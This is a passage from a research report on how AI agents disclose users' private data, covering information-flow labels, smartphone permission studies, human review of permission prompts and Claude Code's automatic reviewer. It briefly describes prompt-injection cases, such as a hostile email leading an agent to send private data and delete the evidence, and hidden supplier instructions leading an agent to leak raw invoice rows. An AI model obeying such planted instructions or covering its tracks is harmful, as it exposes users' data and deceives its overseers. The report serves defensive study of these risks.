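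Whether a 1% miss rate is acceptable depends on the data. It would be acceptable for restaurant preferences, but for a medical note Ana might accept some blocked replies in exchange for fewer misses. If misses were independent, an agent that actually used private data 100 times would have a 63% chance of losing the label at least once. A lost label doesn't always lead to an unauthorized disclosure, because the recipient may be allowed to see the data anyway. The 1% rate is also an average, and it holds only if the agent's work resembles the examples used to set the threshold. An attacker can try to make the work differ from those examples.

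### Where do the labels come from?

A label's accuracy depends on the information used to assign it. Costa and colleagues treated an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, though they note that people may have shared it more widely. Shared documents and calendars have access lists that software can copy. Much of what an agent reads, including most web pages and the output of many tools, has no comparable list of readers. *APPA* (2026) describes a system that accepts tools without labels, so developers can add labels gradually.

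Sensitive data can start with the wrong label. By default, FIDES treats the user's messages as public, so if Ana typed her diagnosis into a request, the software would not restrict where it went. Developers can choose a stricter default, but then the agent needs a release to use anything from the request, such as a delivery address, in a message to an outsider.

An access list records who can open a document, which isn't always the same as who should learn each fact in it. A manager may have access to a shared folder that contains someone's sick note. If the software copies the folder's access list, it will let the agent summarise the note for the manager.

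How finely the software labels data makes a large difference. In the earlier example, a woman's agent told a colleague about her oncology appointment. If the whole calendar has one label, the software must either let the colleague receive everything or block even the fact that Thursday is taken. If each field has its own label, the colleague could be allowed to read the times but not the titles, so the agent could say that she is unavailable on Thursday but not why. FIDES supports field-level labels, but somebody has to decide who may read each field, and an email or a letter has no fields to separate the harmless sentences from the private ones.

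### When a permitted recipient is the wrong one

A set of readers records who may receive data but not when or for what purpose. In Matt Robb's keyboard sale, a label on his home address that listed only Robb would have prevented the agent from arranging a pickup, while one that also listed the buyer would have let the agent send the address as early as the first message.

In contextual integrity terms, this kind of label specifies the recipient but not the transmission principle. A label that let compliance staff receive the criminal record of Julian Mercer, the invented job applicant, would also let an agent include the record in an email to them about office parking.

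Rules about earlier events could supply some of the missing conditions. *APPA* keeps a permanent log of what the agent has done, and a tool's rules can require that an event has or hasn't occurred. A rule could let a selling agent send the address only after the log shows that the seller accepted an offer. This works only for conditions that can be checked in the log, so it wouldn't help with one such as "only if she seems trustworthy".

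Software also has to identify recipients correctly. A label that listed a web domain as a permitted reader would not have stopped the ForcedLeak attack, because the domain kept its name when its owner changed.

Labels alone aren't enough to decide these cases, because often only the user knows the missing information. When a label blocks a message that the user might want to send, somebody has to authorise the release. Two research systems, PRUDENTIA and GAAP, use labels to decide when to ask the user.

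## What did phones teach about asking for access to data?

Smartphone makers had to decide when to ask people for access to their personal data long before AI agents existed. A phone holds its owner's location, contacts, messages and photos, and the owner installs apps from companies she may know nothing about. Apple and Google have tried several ways of asking owners which apps may have which data, and researchers have tested most of them on phones in daily use.

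### A question before reading, none before sending

Android, Google's phone operating system, runs each app in a sandbox and requires permission to access much of what lies outside it. Google's developer guide, *Permissions on Android*, sorts most permissions by risk. An app needs the user's approval for "dangerous" permissions, such as reading her contacts or location, but gets "normal" ones automatically at installation because Google considers them very little risk to her privacy.

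Android Developers' full list of permissions classes INTERNET, which lets an app open connections to other computers, as "normal". According to CommonsWare's *Requesting Permissions*, a handbook for programmers, users can refuse it only by removing the app. The handbook calls it the biggest exception to the rule that normal permissions have little effect on the user, and attributes this to the number of apps that need to go online. When Google introduced permission prompts at the moment of use in Android 6.0, it applied them to dangerous permissions and left normal ones unchanged, according to the Android Open Source Project.

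An app has to ask before it reads the user's location, but can then send the location to anyone without asking again. In terms of contextual integrity, the user approves a type of information and its first recipient, the app, but doesn't approve later recipients or set conditions on what the app does next.

### What apps did with the data

*TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2010) was a modified version of Android that tracked data after an app had read it. When an app read the location, the address book, the microphone or the phone's serial number, TaintDroid labelled the data by type. The label followed the data through calculations, messages between apps and saved files. When labelled data reached the network, TaintDroid recorded the label, the app and the destination. Labels that researchers later designed for agents use the same idea.

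Earlier systems tracked every machine instruction, which made programs run 2 to 20 times slower. TaintDroid tracked each variable inside an app but gave a whole message or file a single label. This meant that one private entry made everything in a file count as private, but it kept the slowdown to about 14% in a test of pure computation.

The researchers started from 1,100 popular free apps, of which 358 requested internet access together with the location, camera or microphone. They picked 30 of the 358 at random and, in May 2010, spent a little over 100 minutes in total using each of them by hand. TaintDroid flagged 105 connections that carried labelled data. The researchers judged 37 of them clearly legitimate, such as requests for a map of the user's surroundings. The other 68 came from 20 of the 30 apps.

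Fifteen apps sent the user's location to advertising servers, sometimes when no advertisement was on the screen. Only two of the fifteen showed a licence agreement, and neither agreement mentioned sending the location. Seven apps sent the phone's unique hardware number to their own servers without telling the user. Two sent the phone number and the SIM card's identifiers along with the location. One app sent such details every time the phone started, beginning right after installation, before the user had opened it.

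One advertising company received the user's coordinates in the web address of an ordinary page request, the same way an agent can send a customer number to a website. Four apps sent the location in a coded format, which a search for readable coordinates would have missed.

The study does not show that two thirds of all apps misused data, because it tested only thirty, all drawn from apps that could both collect data and send it. It did show that a location permission could not distinguish a map's use of location from an advertiser's. The journal version, *TaintDroid* (2014), reports that the researchers repeated the test in 2012 and found potential misuse in a similar fraction of apps.

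### The list before installation

Early Android versions showed users a list of permissions before they installed an app. Users could accept them all or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, tested whether people read and understood the list. They surveyed 308 Android users, recruited through advertisements inside apps, and interviewed 25 others. The interviewees installed a coupon app on their own phones without knowing that the researchers were interested in security.

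In both groups, about 17% looked at the permissions. Of the 24 interviewees whose attention the researchers could assess, four read the list, ten knew it existed but skipped it, and ten had never noticed it. Three of those who skipped it said they used to read such lists but had stopped.

Each survey respondent also answered three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed. Only 3% got all three right, though partly correct answers counted as wrong and 53% of answers included at least one correct choice. Internet access is the permission that matters most for disclosure, and only 41% of the 109 people asked about it knew that it let an app send information to its maker's server.

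Felt and colleagues still thought the permission list had some use. A fifth of the interviewees could describe a time when permissions had made them cancel an installation. These people could protect others by writing reviews, because an app asks everybody for the same permissions.

The list also appeared too early, before people had used the app. They could see that a coupon app could read their location, but they could not know when or why it would do so.

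### Requests that nobody saw

Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, studied what people would refuse if they could see each request. They gave 36 people modified phones to use as their own for a week. The phones logged 27 million uses of permissions. In 75% of these uses, nothing showed the user that the app was running, and in 60% the screen was off.

The phones also took occasional screenshots when an app used one of 12 sensitive permissions. At the end of the week, each participant looked at some of these screenshots, learned what data the app had been accessing, and said whether they would have blocked it. Participants said they would have blocked 35% of 423 requests, and 30 of the 36 would have blocked at least one. "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am," one said. In about half of the refusals, people thought the app did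 not need the data to work. In about a third, they considered the data too private.

The participants would have refused 29% of requests from apps they could see and 43% of requests from apps they could not. An app on the screen gives the user a clue to what the data is for. Someone looking for a street on a map can guess why the app needs her location, but the same request has no obvious explanation when the app is not on the screen.

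An app's visibility mattered more than the kind of data it requested. In a statistical model of decisions made while the screen was on, the best predictors were the app, its visibility and the individual user. Adding the type of permission made the model fit worse. As contextual integrity would predict, people did not have one answer for location and another for text messages.

These answers were hypothetical, and some participants may have been wrong about what an app needed. With a fuller explanation, they might have refused fewer requests.

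Android showed a location icon only when an app used the GPS receiver. Apps mostly inferred the phone's location from mobile masts and nearby Wi-Fi networks instead, so the icon appeared for just 0.04% of location requests.

Asking users to approve every request was unworkable. Even counting only the requests that gave an app sensitive data, each phone averaged 5,111 a day, or one every 17 seconds.

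The 12 permissions came from an earlier proposal about which permissions a phone should ask about at the moment of use. The proposal included sending text messages because of the risk of phone charges and spam, which are side effects that don't depend on what a message reveals.

### Asking on first use

Apple's iPhones asked the user the first time an app tried to access her location, contacts or photos, and Google later adopted this approach in Android 6.0. The first answer becomes a standing permission or refusal for that app and that kind of data.

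*The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017) measured how well a user's first answer predicts later ones. In early 2016, 131 people used modified phones for an average of 32 days. About once a day, they saw a prompt describing something an app had just accessed and said whether they would have allowed it. Of their 4,224 answers, 60% were refusals.

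Because people answered several times about the same app and data, the researchers could count how often a first answer matched the later ones. Suppose someone would let a photo app use her location while she takes pictures but not while the app is in the background. If the first question comes while she is taking pictures, her "yes" will be wrong for every background request.

The researchers also found two kinds of user. About 53% allowed or refused nearly everything. The other 47% varied their answers with the circumstances.

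| Policy | Matches the wishes of users who vary | Matches the wishes of consistent users | All users | Questions per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything at installation | 44% | 6% | 25% | 0 |
| Ask once per app and type of data | 64% | 93% | 85% | 12 |
| Ask once per app, type of data and visibility | 64% | 93% | 83% | 16 |

(The percentages are medians, so the figure for all users is not an average of the two groups.)

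Asking on first use was a large improvement on asking at installation, but most of its success came from people who would have given the same answer every time. For those whose answers depended on the circumstances, applying their first answer to later requests was wrong about a third of the time. The third policy asked again when the app moved into or out of view, which led to more questions but no gain in accuracy. Visibility clearly influenced people's answers, but adding that one condition was too crude to capture what they were responding to.

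Wijesekera and colleagues treat 85% as an upper limit. In their earlier study, 79% of first requests revealed nothing sensitive, for example because the app was only checking whether the phone had a GPS receiver. Android would prompt the user for permission at that point, and the answer would also cover later readings of the phone's actual location.

The researchers then trained software to predict each person's decisions from their earlier answers, other people's answers and the circumstances of the request. After 12 questions, it was right 96.8% of the time. A careful system mattered most for users who varied their answers. For them, the software made 43% fewer errors than asking on first use, but still got about one decision in five wrong.

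### When the answer has consequences

Refusals in that study did not actually block access. *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) recorded real decisions by 1,719 people in ten countries, who used their own phones for 30 days. Across about 36,000 decisions, people refused far less often, turning down 15.4% of requests that came without an explanation from the app and 7.1% of those with one.

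The 15% and 60% figures can both be right. A user who refuses a request on a real phone may lose a feature she wants. A first request also tends to come while she is using the app, whereas the 2017 study focused on the most frequent requests, many of them from apps that were not visible on screen. Together, the results suggest that people readily agree when asked but would object to some of what their agreement later permits.

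Expectations mattered here too. People were more than twice as likely to refuse a request they had not expected, even after the researchers accounted for influences such as country and attitudes to privacy.

The result on explanations calls for more caution because apps chose whether to explain their requests, and those that did may have differed in other ways. Some apps also asked their own question before the official one. Users who refuse the first question never see the second, so a count of official refusals leaves them out. Cao and colleagues recorded these extra questions to measure the effect. They also cite earlier research which found that a significant proportion of Android apps' explanations gave an incorrect purpose. An explanation may therefore lead users to consent without informing them.

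### Grants that outlast their reason

A permission can stay in force long after users have forgotten why they gave it. Google addressed this in Android 11 by letting users grant some permissions for one occasion only and by withdrawing permissions from apps they no longer use. Android 12 added a dashboard showing which apps have access to what.

*I do (not) need that Feature!* (Prange, Knierim et al., 2024) tracked permission changes on the phones of 132 people, mostly young Europeans, for two weeks. Participants mainly withdrew permissions from apps they seldom used, or permissions that an app did not need for its main function. They often withdrew several within a short time. This pattern looks more like occasional tidying than a response to a particular misuse. The study provides little evidence about one-time grants, because its software compared settings every two hours and could not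 always distinguish changes made by the user from those made by Android.

An approval can also cover more than the user was asked about. Android puts related permissions into groups so that it can ask fewer questions. *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (2026) examines how an app on Android 16 can use its approval for one permission to gain another in the same group without a new prompt. If reading and sending text messages were in one group, for instance, an app that was allowed to read messages could gain the ability to send them too. Similarly, in Claude Code, approval to fetch pages from a site can also let sandboxed commands upload files to it.

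### Apple's tracking prompt

In 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask before tracking the user across other companies' apps and websites. This question is about what companies will do with data about her, so it is closer to a question about disclosure than a request for camera access is.

If the user refuses, the phone withholds its advertising identifier, a number that lets companies recognise the same phone in different apps. Apple's rules also forbid the app from tracking her by other means, such as her email address, but the phone cannot enforce this because it cannot observe what a company does on its own servers. So although the prompt is about how data is used, the phone only controls access to one source of it.

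An agent's permission system has one advantage over a phone's: it can inspect a message before the agent sends it and may know who will receive it. But it has no more control than a phone's over what the recipient does afterwards.

### Making the user's action the permission

In 2012, Franziska Roesner and colleagues proposed user-driven access control, which avoids many permission prompts. The operating system supplies buttons for actions such as taking a photo or sharing a location, and the app places them in its own screens. When the user presses the location button, she both gives the command and permits the app to receive her location for that purpose. The operating system draws the button and checks that a person pressed it, so the app can't disguise it or press it on her behalf.

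People's expectations fit this design. In a study reported in *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android*, participants watched slideshows of someone using an invented app and said which data they expected it to access. They were much more likely to expect access after a related action, such as a button press, than in the background. Seeing the app access data after one such action did not lead them to expect background access later. A button press is good evidence that the user wants access now, but poor evidence that she wants it to continue.

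Android's Photo Picker applies the same principle. The user chooses particular photos, and the app can open only those, so she doesn't have to answer a general request for access to her photo library. But once the app has a photo, the picker does not control where the app sends it.

Wijesekera and colleagues object that apps use sensitive data too often for every use to have its own button, and that many legitimate uses begin without the user doing anything. A running app, for example, has to keep recording the route for an hour after the user presses "start". User-driven access control works best when a person naturally selects the data as part of the task.

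Another alternative is to tell people after apps have used their data. The 2015 study *Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!*, by Hazim Almuhimedi and colleagues, tested this. Participants first had a week with a tool for changing permissions, then began to receive notices of how often apps had used their data. In response, 95% reviewed their permissions and 58% restricted some of them further.

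A notice comes too late to stop the disclosure it describes. The harm may be small for a location reading, because tomorrow's readings matter as much as today's and the user can still stop those, but disclosing a diagnosis even once may do all the harm.

### Data that arrived by another route

A permission protects data only if the app has no other way to obtain it. Felt and colleagues learned that any Android app of the time could view the photo library without permission, and apps could work out a user's location from the names of nearby Wi-Fi networks.

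Joel Reardon and colleagues searched for such routes systematically in *50 Ways to Leak Your Data* (2019). They ran tens of thousands of apps on a modified version of Android and looked for personal data in the network traffic of apps that had no permission to read it. They then worked out how those apps had obtained it. Some had used a side channel, an unprotected place where the same information is available. Others had used a covert channel, in which an app with permission leaves the data where an app without permission can find it.

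The researchers discovered these routes by checking what apps sent. Monitoring what the apps read through the protected route would have missed them, because the apps never used it. This is a practical reason to check outgoing data, even in a system that already controls access to sources.

Agents have more side channels than apps do, because the same fact tends to appear in many places. A woman who refuses an agent access to her calendar may still have an appointment confirmation from the oncology clinic in her inbox. The agent can come across it while searching her mail for something else, without trying to get around her refusal.

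### How far the comparison with agents holds

Relying on a user's first answer causes almost the same trouble with agents as with phones. Matt Robb chose "Allow Always" when Muse asked about Marketplace messages, and the permission then covered a reply that contained his home address. Similarly, a phone user might allow location access for a map and later learn that an advertiser has the location. If agents' users resemble phone users, about half would want different answers in different circumstances, and a standing permission works worst for them.

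Circumstances matter for agents too, though visibility may not matter in the same way. People were more suspicious when phone apps accessed data out of sight, and most of an agent's work happens out of sight. But a person who has asked an agent to sell a keyboard expects it to work while she does something else, so being out of sight may be less of a warning sign than it was for an alarm clock app that read the user's location. Whether the disclosure serves the task she gave the agent is probably a better clue.

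That clue is harder to standardise for agents, because a general agent's purpose is less stable than an app's. Phone users could consider whether a weather app needed their location. Whether an agent needs a passport number depends on whether it is booking a flight or answering a survey, and the same agent may do both. But the agent's software has the user's request in writing, whereas a phone's operating system had only the app on the screen as evidence of the user's purpose.

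Phones also rely on a short, fixed list of data types. Android has separate permissions for the calendar, contacts and text messages, and TaintDroid could label everything from the GPS receiver as location without reading it. An agent with access to a mailbox may find a diagnosis, a payslip and a pizza receipt in the same folder. Permission to read mail covers all three, so to treat them differently the system has to judge their contents, which phone systems seldom had to do.

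Users may have a more manageable number of decisions to make if agents ask only about disclosures. Phone apps read sensitive data every few seconds, mostly through repeated automatic checks. Agents can also make many calls, especially when they search the web, but messages that reveal a private fact to a new person are probably much rarer. The phone studies rule out asking users about every access, but asking about every disclosure that matters may still be workable if software can identify those disclosures.

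Public scrutiny would protect users of agents less than it protects phone users. Enck and colleagues could test 30 apps and learn something that applied to everyone who had installed them. What an agent discloses depends on the user's own files and requests, and may change from one run to the next. A user can learn from other customers' reviews that a product is careless, but not whether her own agent has just mentioned her clinic appointment.

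User-driven access control can also be applied to agents. If a user writes "send my CV to Ben", she has named the information and the recipient, so asking her to confirm both would add little. Anthropic's rule that the user must have authorised "those details for that recipient" works in this way. But people who delegate a task usually leave the details to the agent. Someone who writes "sort out the pickup with the buyer" hasn't chosen any data to share, so the system has nothing like a button press to treat as permission to send her address.

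## Do people read permission prompts and judge them correctly?

When a user's request does not make clear what an agent may share, the agent's software can ask her. Asking protects her data only if she reads the question, understands what data the agent would share, and refuses if she objects. The most direct evidence on whether people do this comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, when it announced that its automatic reviewer would become the default in Claude Code.

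### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They answered permission prompts while working in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its usual text, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the prompt did not run the dangerous command, because only the displayed text had changed.

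The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that the reviewer had allowed. Using the testers as a second check behind the reviewer would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89% to 89.6%.

Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue, the decline in attention when people answer many similar prompts, could explain that drop. It is a weaker explanation for why testers approved about five in six dangerous commands early in the session. Some may have brought a habit of approving prompts from earlier work. Others may not have understood the command, or may have seen no reason to protect a test machine.

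People guarding their own files would probably do better than Anthropic's testers. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* describes a laboratory study of browser warnings in which 46% of participants said they clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Anthropic's testers had the same two reasons to approve.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was replacing prompts with its own reviewer. Its account of the experiment gives no figure for harmless commands that the testers or the reviewer refused, so the comparison covers only one kind of error. The commands were also dangerous operations, not disclosures of personal data. A user needs technical knowledge to recognise a destructive command. She can recognise her home address without it, but she still has to decide whether to give it to a particular buyer at that time.

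*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a very different rate from an experiment with a different set-up. People without software backgrounds had to approve or block each of 18 everyday actions, and they blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the task. They had good reason to keep reading, because the prompts described each action in plain words and seven of the 18 actions went beyond the task. Neither this percentage nor the earlier one is a fixed measure of how carefully people check prompts.

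### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic gave a 97% approval rate as a reason for the change (an earlier Anthropic article put the rate at 93%). A high approval rate does not by itself show that people are careless. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all commands. The rate is worrying only when combined with the experiment, which tested what people do when the command is bad.

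Users behave differently when Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, and reject 39% of these plans. A user may reject a plan simply because she prefers another approach, so the two rates do not measure the same kind of caution. But the contrast suggests that the same people will stop and disagree when asked about something they have an opinion on.

Many users also set up rules to see fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which amounts to much the same thing. The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

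*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links these habits to damage. Of 290 reports about agents and users' files, 105 involved a failure of user review. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without prompts, often to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, such as a prompt for `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. The reports cover cases where something went wrong, so they do not show how often switching off prompts causes harm.

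*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports similar findings from interviews and a survey of software practitioners. How closely people watched an agent depended on how risky the task felt and how much they trusted the agent, but also on how much time they had and how tired they were. A user's repeated approvals are therefore poor evidence of what she would accept if she had time to think.

### Choosing the agent's reply over one's own

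Zhang, Guo and Li (2024) ran the closest study of disclosure itself, *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*. They gave each of 300 Americans one of six invented situations from PrivacyLens, the test of agents' messages described earlier. In one, the participant answered a message from their mother asking about work. In another, they posted a personal update for their team on Slack.

Each participant first wrote the message they would normally send, then read an agent's message that contained every detail the researchers had marked as inappropriate to share. Participants said whether they preferred their own message, preferred the agent's, or thought both were good. The researchers did not mention privacy until participants had chosen. They then listed the private details and the recipient, and participants rated how harmful it would be to share each detail. This let the researchers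 measure leaks by each participant's own standard.

Zhang and colleagues report that 48.0% of participants favoured the agent's message or liked both. In their own drafts, participants had revealed an average of 15.7% of the details they later called harmful. That share rose to 38.4% in the messages they chose, or 55.0% if "both are good" counts as accepting the agent's version.

Those two higher figures do not fit the rest of the paper, which sorts participants into six groups.

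| Share of participants | Message they favoured | Their view of the private details once listed |
|---|---|---|
| 28.3% | Their own, because the agent revealed too much | Harmful |
| 12.7% | Their own, mostly for its personal voice | Harmful |
| 7.3% | Their own, often for its personal voice | Not harmful |
| 21.3% | The agent's, or both | Harmful |
| 19.3% | The agent's, or both | Not harmful |
| 9.7% | Some their own, some the agent's | Harmful, though their own drafts had included them |

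(Four people fitted none of the groups.)

Only the 64 people who favoured the agent's message and later called its details harmful could have raised the average leakage rate. People who kept their own drafts leaked no more than before, those who saw no harm count as leaking nothing under the researchers' definition, and the rest had already shared the same details themselves. The 64 had revealed 9.6% of the harmful details in their own drafts, and accepted a message that revealed all of them. Averaged over 300 people, this raises the rate by about 19 percentage points, to roughly 35%. The rate is about 29% if only a strict preference for the agent's message counts. The published figures may be based on counting everyone who favoured the agent's message as leaking, including people who saw nothing wrong with it.

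The leak rate still roughly doubled, and the reasons people gave help explain why. Of the 64, 56.2% praised the agent's message for its detail, and some of that detail was the private information.

The experiment was in one respect easier for participants than real use would be, because they had just written their own version to compare with the agent's. A person who delegates her email has no such draft. But the experiment may have exaggerated the problem, because the researchers picked agent messages that leaked everything, and a list of private details may have prompted people to call things harmful that they would not otherwise have worried about. Participants also chose the better of two messages, which is a different task from approving or refusing one.

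About 64% of participants said they would still rather review the agent's message than let it go out automatically. The share who mentioned privacy among their concerns about such agents rose from 15.3% before they saw the list to 36.7% afterwards.

### Supervising an agent that has gone wrong

Later experiments put people in charge of agents that an attacker had compromised. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) had 303 people do ordinary work with an agent, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email. Each person did three of nine tasks, and the agent was compromised in all nine. In one task, a hostile email made the agent send out private information and then delete the evidence.

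Participants saw one of three kinds of warning: a general notice at the start, a small reminder beside every reply, or an alert that stopped their work when the agent's output looked suspicious. They then answered a neutral question about whether they had noticed anything unusual.

| Warning | Noticed something unusual | Correctly described the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Notice at the start | 8.6% | 2.7% |
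| Reminder beside every reply | 20.0% | not stated |
| Alert that interrupted the task | 25.0% | 17.2% |

Only about a quarter of the people who got the notice at the start remembered seeing it. Interrupting participants with an alert helped, but mostly when they could check the result quickly. In a task about cover letters, the share who noticed a problem rose from 6.3% with the notice to 40% with the alert. In the email task, where data leaked, it rose only from 9.3% to 15%. An alert gives people little to check if it doesn't show them what data was sent or where it went.

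Alerts also had an unwanted effect. Participants who missed an attack often trusted the agent more after seeing warnings, because they took the warnings as a sign of a well-protected product. (The exact percentages need some caution. Li and colleagues describe three groups of about 100 people, but their table of results gives groups of 183, 60 and 60.)

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests what a prompt should show. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, then ask to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so a prompt that shows only the next step does not reveal the problem.

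They randomly gave 80 volunteers one of four prompts, and each person made 12 decisions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps too | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
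| The same facts, with the consequence stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the missing facts. Arranging those facts around the consequence may have helped further, but with 20 people per group, the adjusted difference could plausibly be anywhere from 20 points better to 4 points worse. People also became a little more likely to refuse legitimate requests.

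Half of the requests in this experiment were unsafe, a share nobody would meet in daily life. Participants never saw a long run of harmless prompts, from which they would have learned to stop reading. The best prompt took 33 seconds to answer, about twice as long as the plain one. A hundred of them would take 55 minutes, and few people would keep that up.

Supervision can also help in other situations. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* compared how people handled websites with manipulative designs when working alone and when overseeing OpenAI's Operator on the same kind of task. Each participant did eight tasks of each type. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, overseeing an agent helped people avoid the manipulation, but it narrowed their attention and took mental effort.

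### Habituation and false alarms

People stop noticing a signal that keeps appearing without consequence, an effect psychologists call habituation. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Anthony Vance, Bonnie Anderson and colleagues measured it with brain scans and eye tracking as people viewed computer warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell as the warnings repeated and recovered only partly between days. It fell less when the warnings kept changing in appearance.

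The same researchers ran a three-week field experiment with permission warnings for phone apps. People heeded the warnings less as the weeks went by, but those whose warnings changed appearance kept heeding them much more often than those whose warnings stayed the same. Part of the decline therefore comes from how the brain handles repetition, so telling users to be more careful is unlikely to remove that part.

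Something similar may be happening to people who review agents' code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes that AI agents had proposed on GitHub. Reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Over the same span, their comments on individual lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects did not rise, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

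The agents' code may have improved, which would justify more approvals, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality. They consider habituation the better explanation because the reviewers who became most approving also cut their comments most, but reviewers with good reason to trust the code would also have less to say about it. The reviewers were also working carefully, with hours between a proposal and its answer, whereas a permission prompt interrupts someone mid-task and leaves less time for judgment.

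Studies of browser warnings provide the best evidence that people do not always click through. Akhawe and Felt counted how often people continued to a site after a warning. Their data covered more than 25 million warnings and came from the browsers of consenting users in May and June 2013.

| Warning | Continued in Firefox | Continued in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install harmful software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
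| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser cannot confirm the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Warnings about harmful software and fake sites were almost always correct, and most people obeyed them. Warnings about a site's identity often appeared because a legitimate site was badly set up. Users had learned from experience that these warnings could be false, and ignored them more often than the others.

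The large gap between the two browsers suggests that design matters too. Firefox remembered a user's exception for a site by default, while Chrome showed its identity warning on every visit, so Chrome's users may have grown tired of it. Firefox's warning also looked more alarming. But design doesn't explain the whole gap, because Chrome gave users no way to continue on some sensitive sites. Akhawe and Felt estimate that leaving those cases out of the count could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points.

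Decision times are also consistent with fatigue. Chrome users clicked through about half of the most common identity warnings within 1.7 seconds, while the rarer warning about an expired certificate took them 2.7 seconds. They also continued past the common warning more often, 81.8% of the time compared with 57.4% for the expired certificate warning.

Google later redesigned its identity warning so that colour and layout steered people towards leaving the site. After the release, the share of people who heeded the warning rose from 37% to 62%. But eWeek's *Google Study Shows Users Fail to Understand Security Warnings* reports that the researchers found people still understood the threat poorly, whichever text they read.

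### Three ways a prompt can fail

A user who approves something she would have wanted to refuse may not have looked at the prompt, may not have understood it, or may have looked and agreed too readily. All three cases produce the same click on "approve", but they need different remedies.

The surest way to keep people from ignoring prompts is to ask less often, because both habituation and the wish to switch prompts off grow with the number of prompts. Changing a prompt's appearance slows the decline in attention, and requiring people to interact with the important text can too. Cristian Bravo-Lillo and colleagues had people answer the same pop-up many times and then changed a line of text in it. Designs that required people to interact with that line, for example by typing it, stayed more effective with repetition than designs that only highlighted it.

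Adding another "are you sure?" does much less. Firefox's identity warning took three clicks to bypass, and 84% of people who made the first two also made the third. People seem to decide once and then click whatever remains. For Matt Robb's keyboard sale, one prompt that shows his street address would be better than two that ask whether to answer the buyer.

Better design can fix most failures to understand a prompt. Hossain and colleagues' participants understood more and approved fewer unsafe requests when they saw the relevant facts. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the private details became obvious to many people once somebody listed them. The prompt itself has to include the important facts, because people seldom look for them. Users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's identity warnings.

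Some disclosures are hard to explain even in a good prompt. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, participants who saw the consequence stated in one place approved seven of 30 unsafe requests, the same number as participants who saw the log. A prompt also cannot include information that the software has not detected, such as the fact that a file contains medical data.

Some people read and understand a warning but trust the site or agent more, which can happen even when the warning is correct. *Your Reputation Precedes You*, by Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, found that Chrome users reliably heeded malware warnings about sites they had never visited, but were much less predictable about sites they knew. Users may come to trust an agent in the same way after it has answered their email well for months, and may approve a message that discloses personal data because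 the earlier ones were fine.

Stronger visual steering would make some of these people refuse, as it did in Chrome. Steering suits malware warnings because leaving the site is nearly always right. With personal data, the right answer depends on who receives it and when, as it did in Robb's sale, so a more useful prompt would make the facts harder to miss and make it equally easy to allow or refuse.

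Agreeing to a disclosure is not always a mistake. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 19.3% of participants favoured the agent's message or liked both, and still saw no harm in its details after reading the list. If the details are their own, they are entitled to share them, and a permission system that overruled them would be paternalistic.

On average, participants rated leaks of other people's information as less harmful than leaks of their own. In one of the six situations, the participant played a therapist writing a public post about recovery treatment, and the agent's version revealed a patient's progress. A clearer prompt would not solve this, because the user may understand the disclosure and still approve it, though only the patient had the right to do so.

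## Can software decide in the user's place?

When users approve permission prompts without considering them, a company can have software decide instead. One option is an automatic reviewer, like those in Claude Code and Codex. Another is a preference predictor, which estimates whether the user would allow a tool call, mostly from their earlier answers. Preference predictors for agents are still mainly research prototypes.

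### How Claude Code's reviewer decides

Anthropic's reviewer has two stages. In the first, a model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, then gives a one-word answer on whether to block the latest call. Anthropic instructs it to block when in doubt. If the model allows the call, it runs at once. Otherwise, the model rereads the same material and reasons through it before giving a final answer. Most calls pass the first stage and skip this slower check.

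Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of its own.

| Test set | Error counted | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls from its employees' sessions | Harmless call blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
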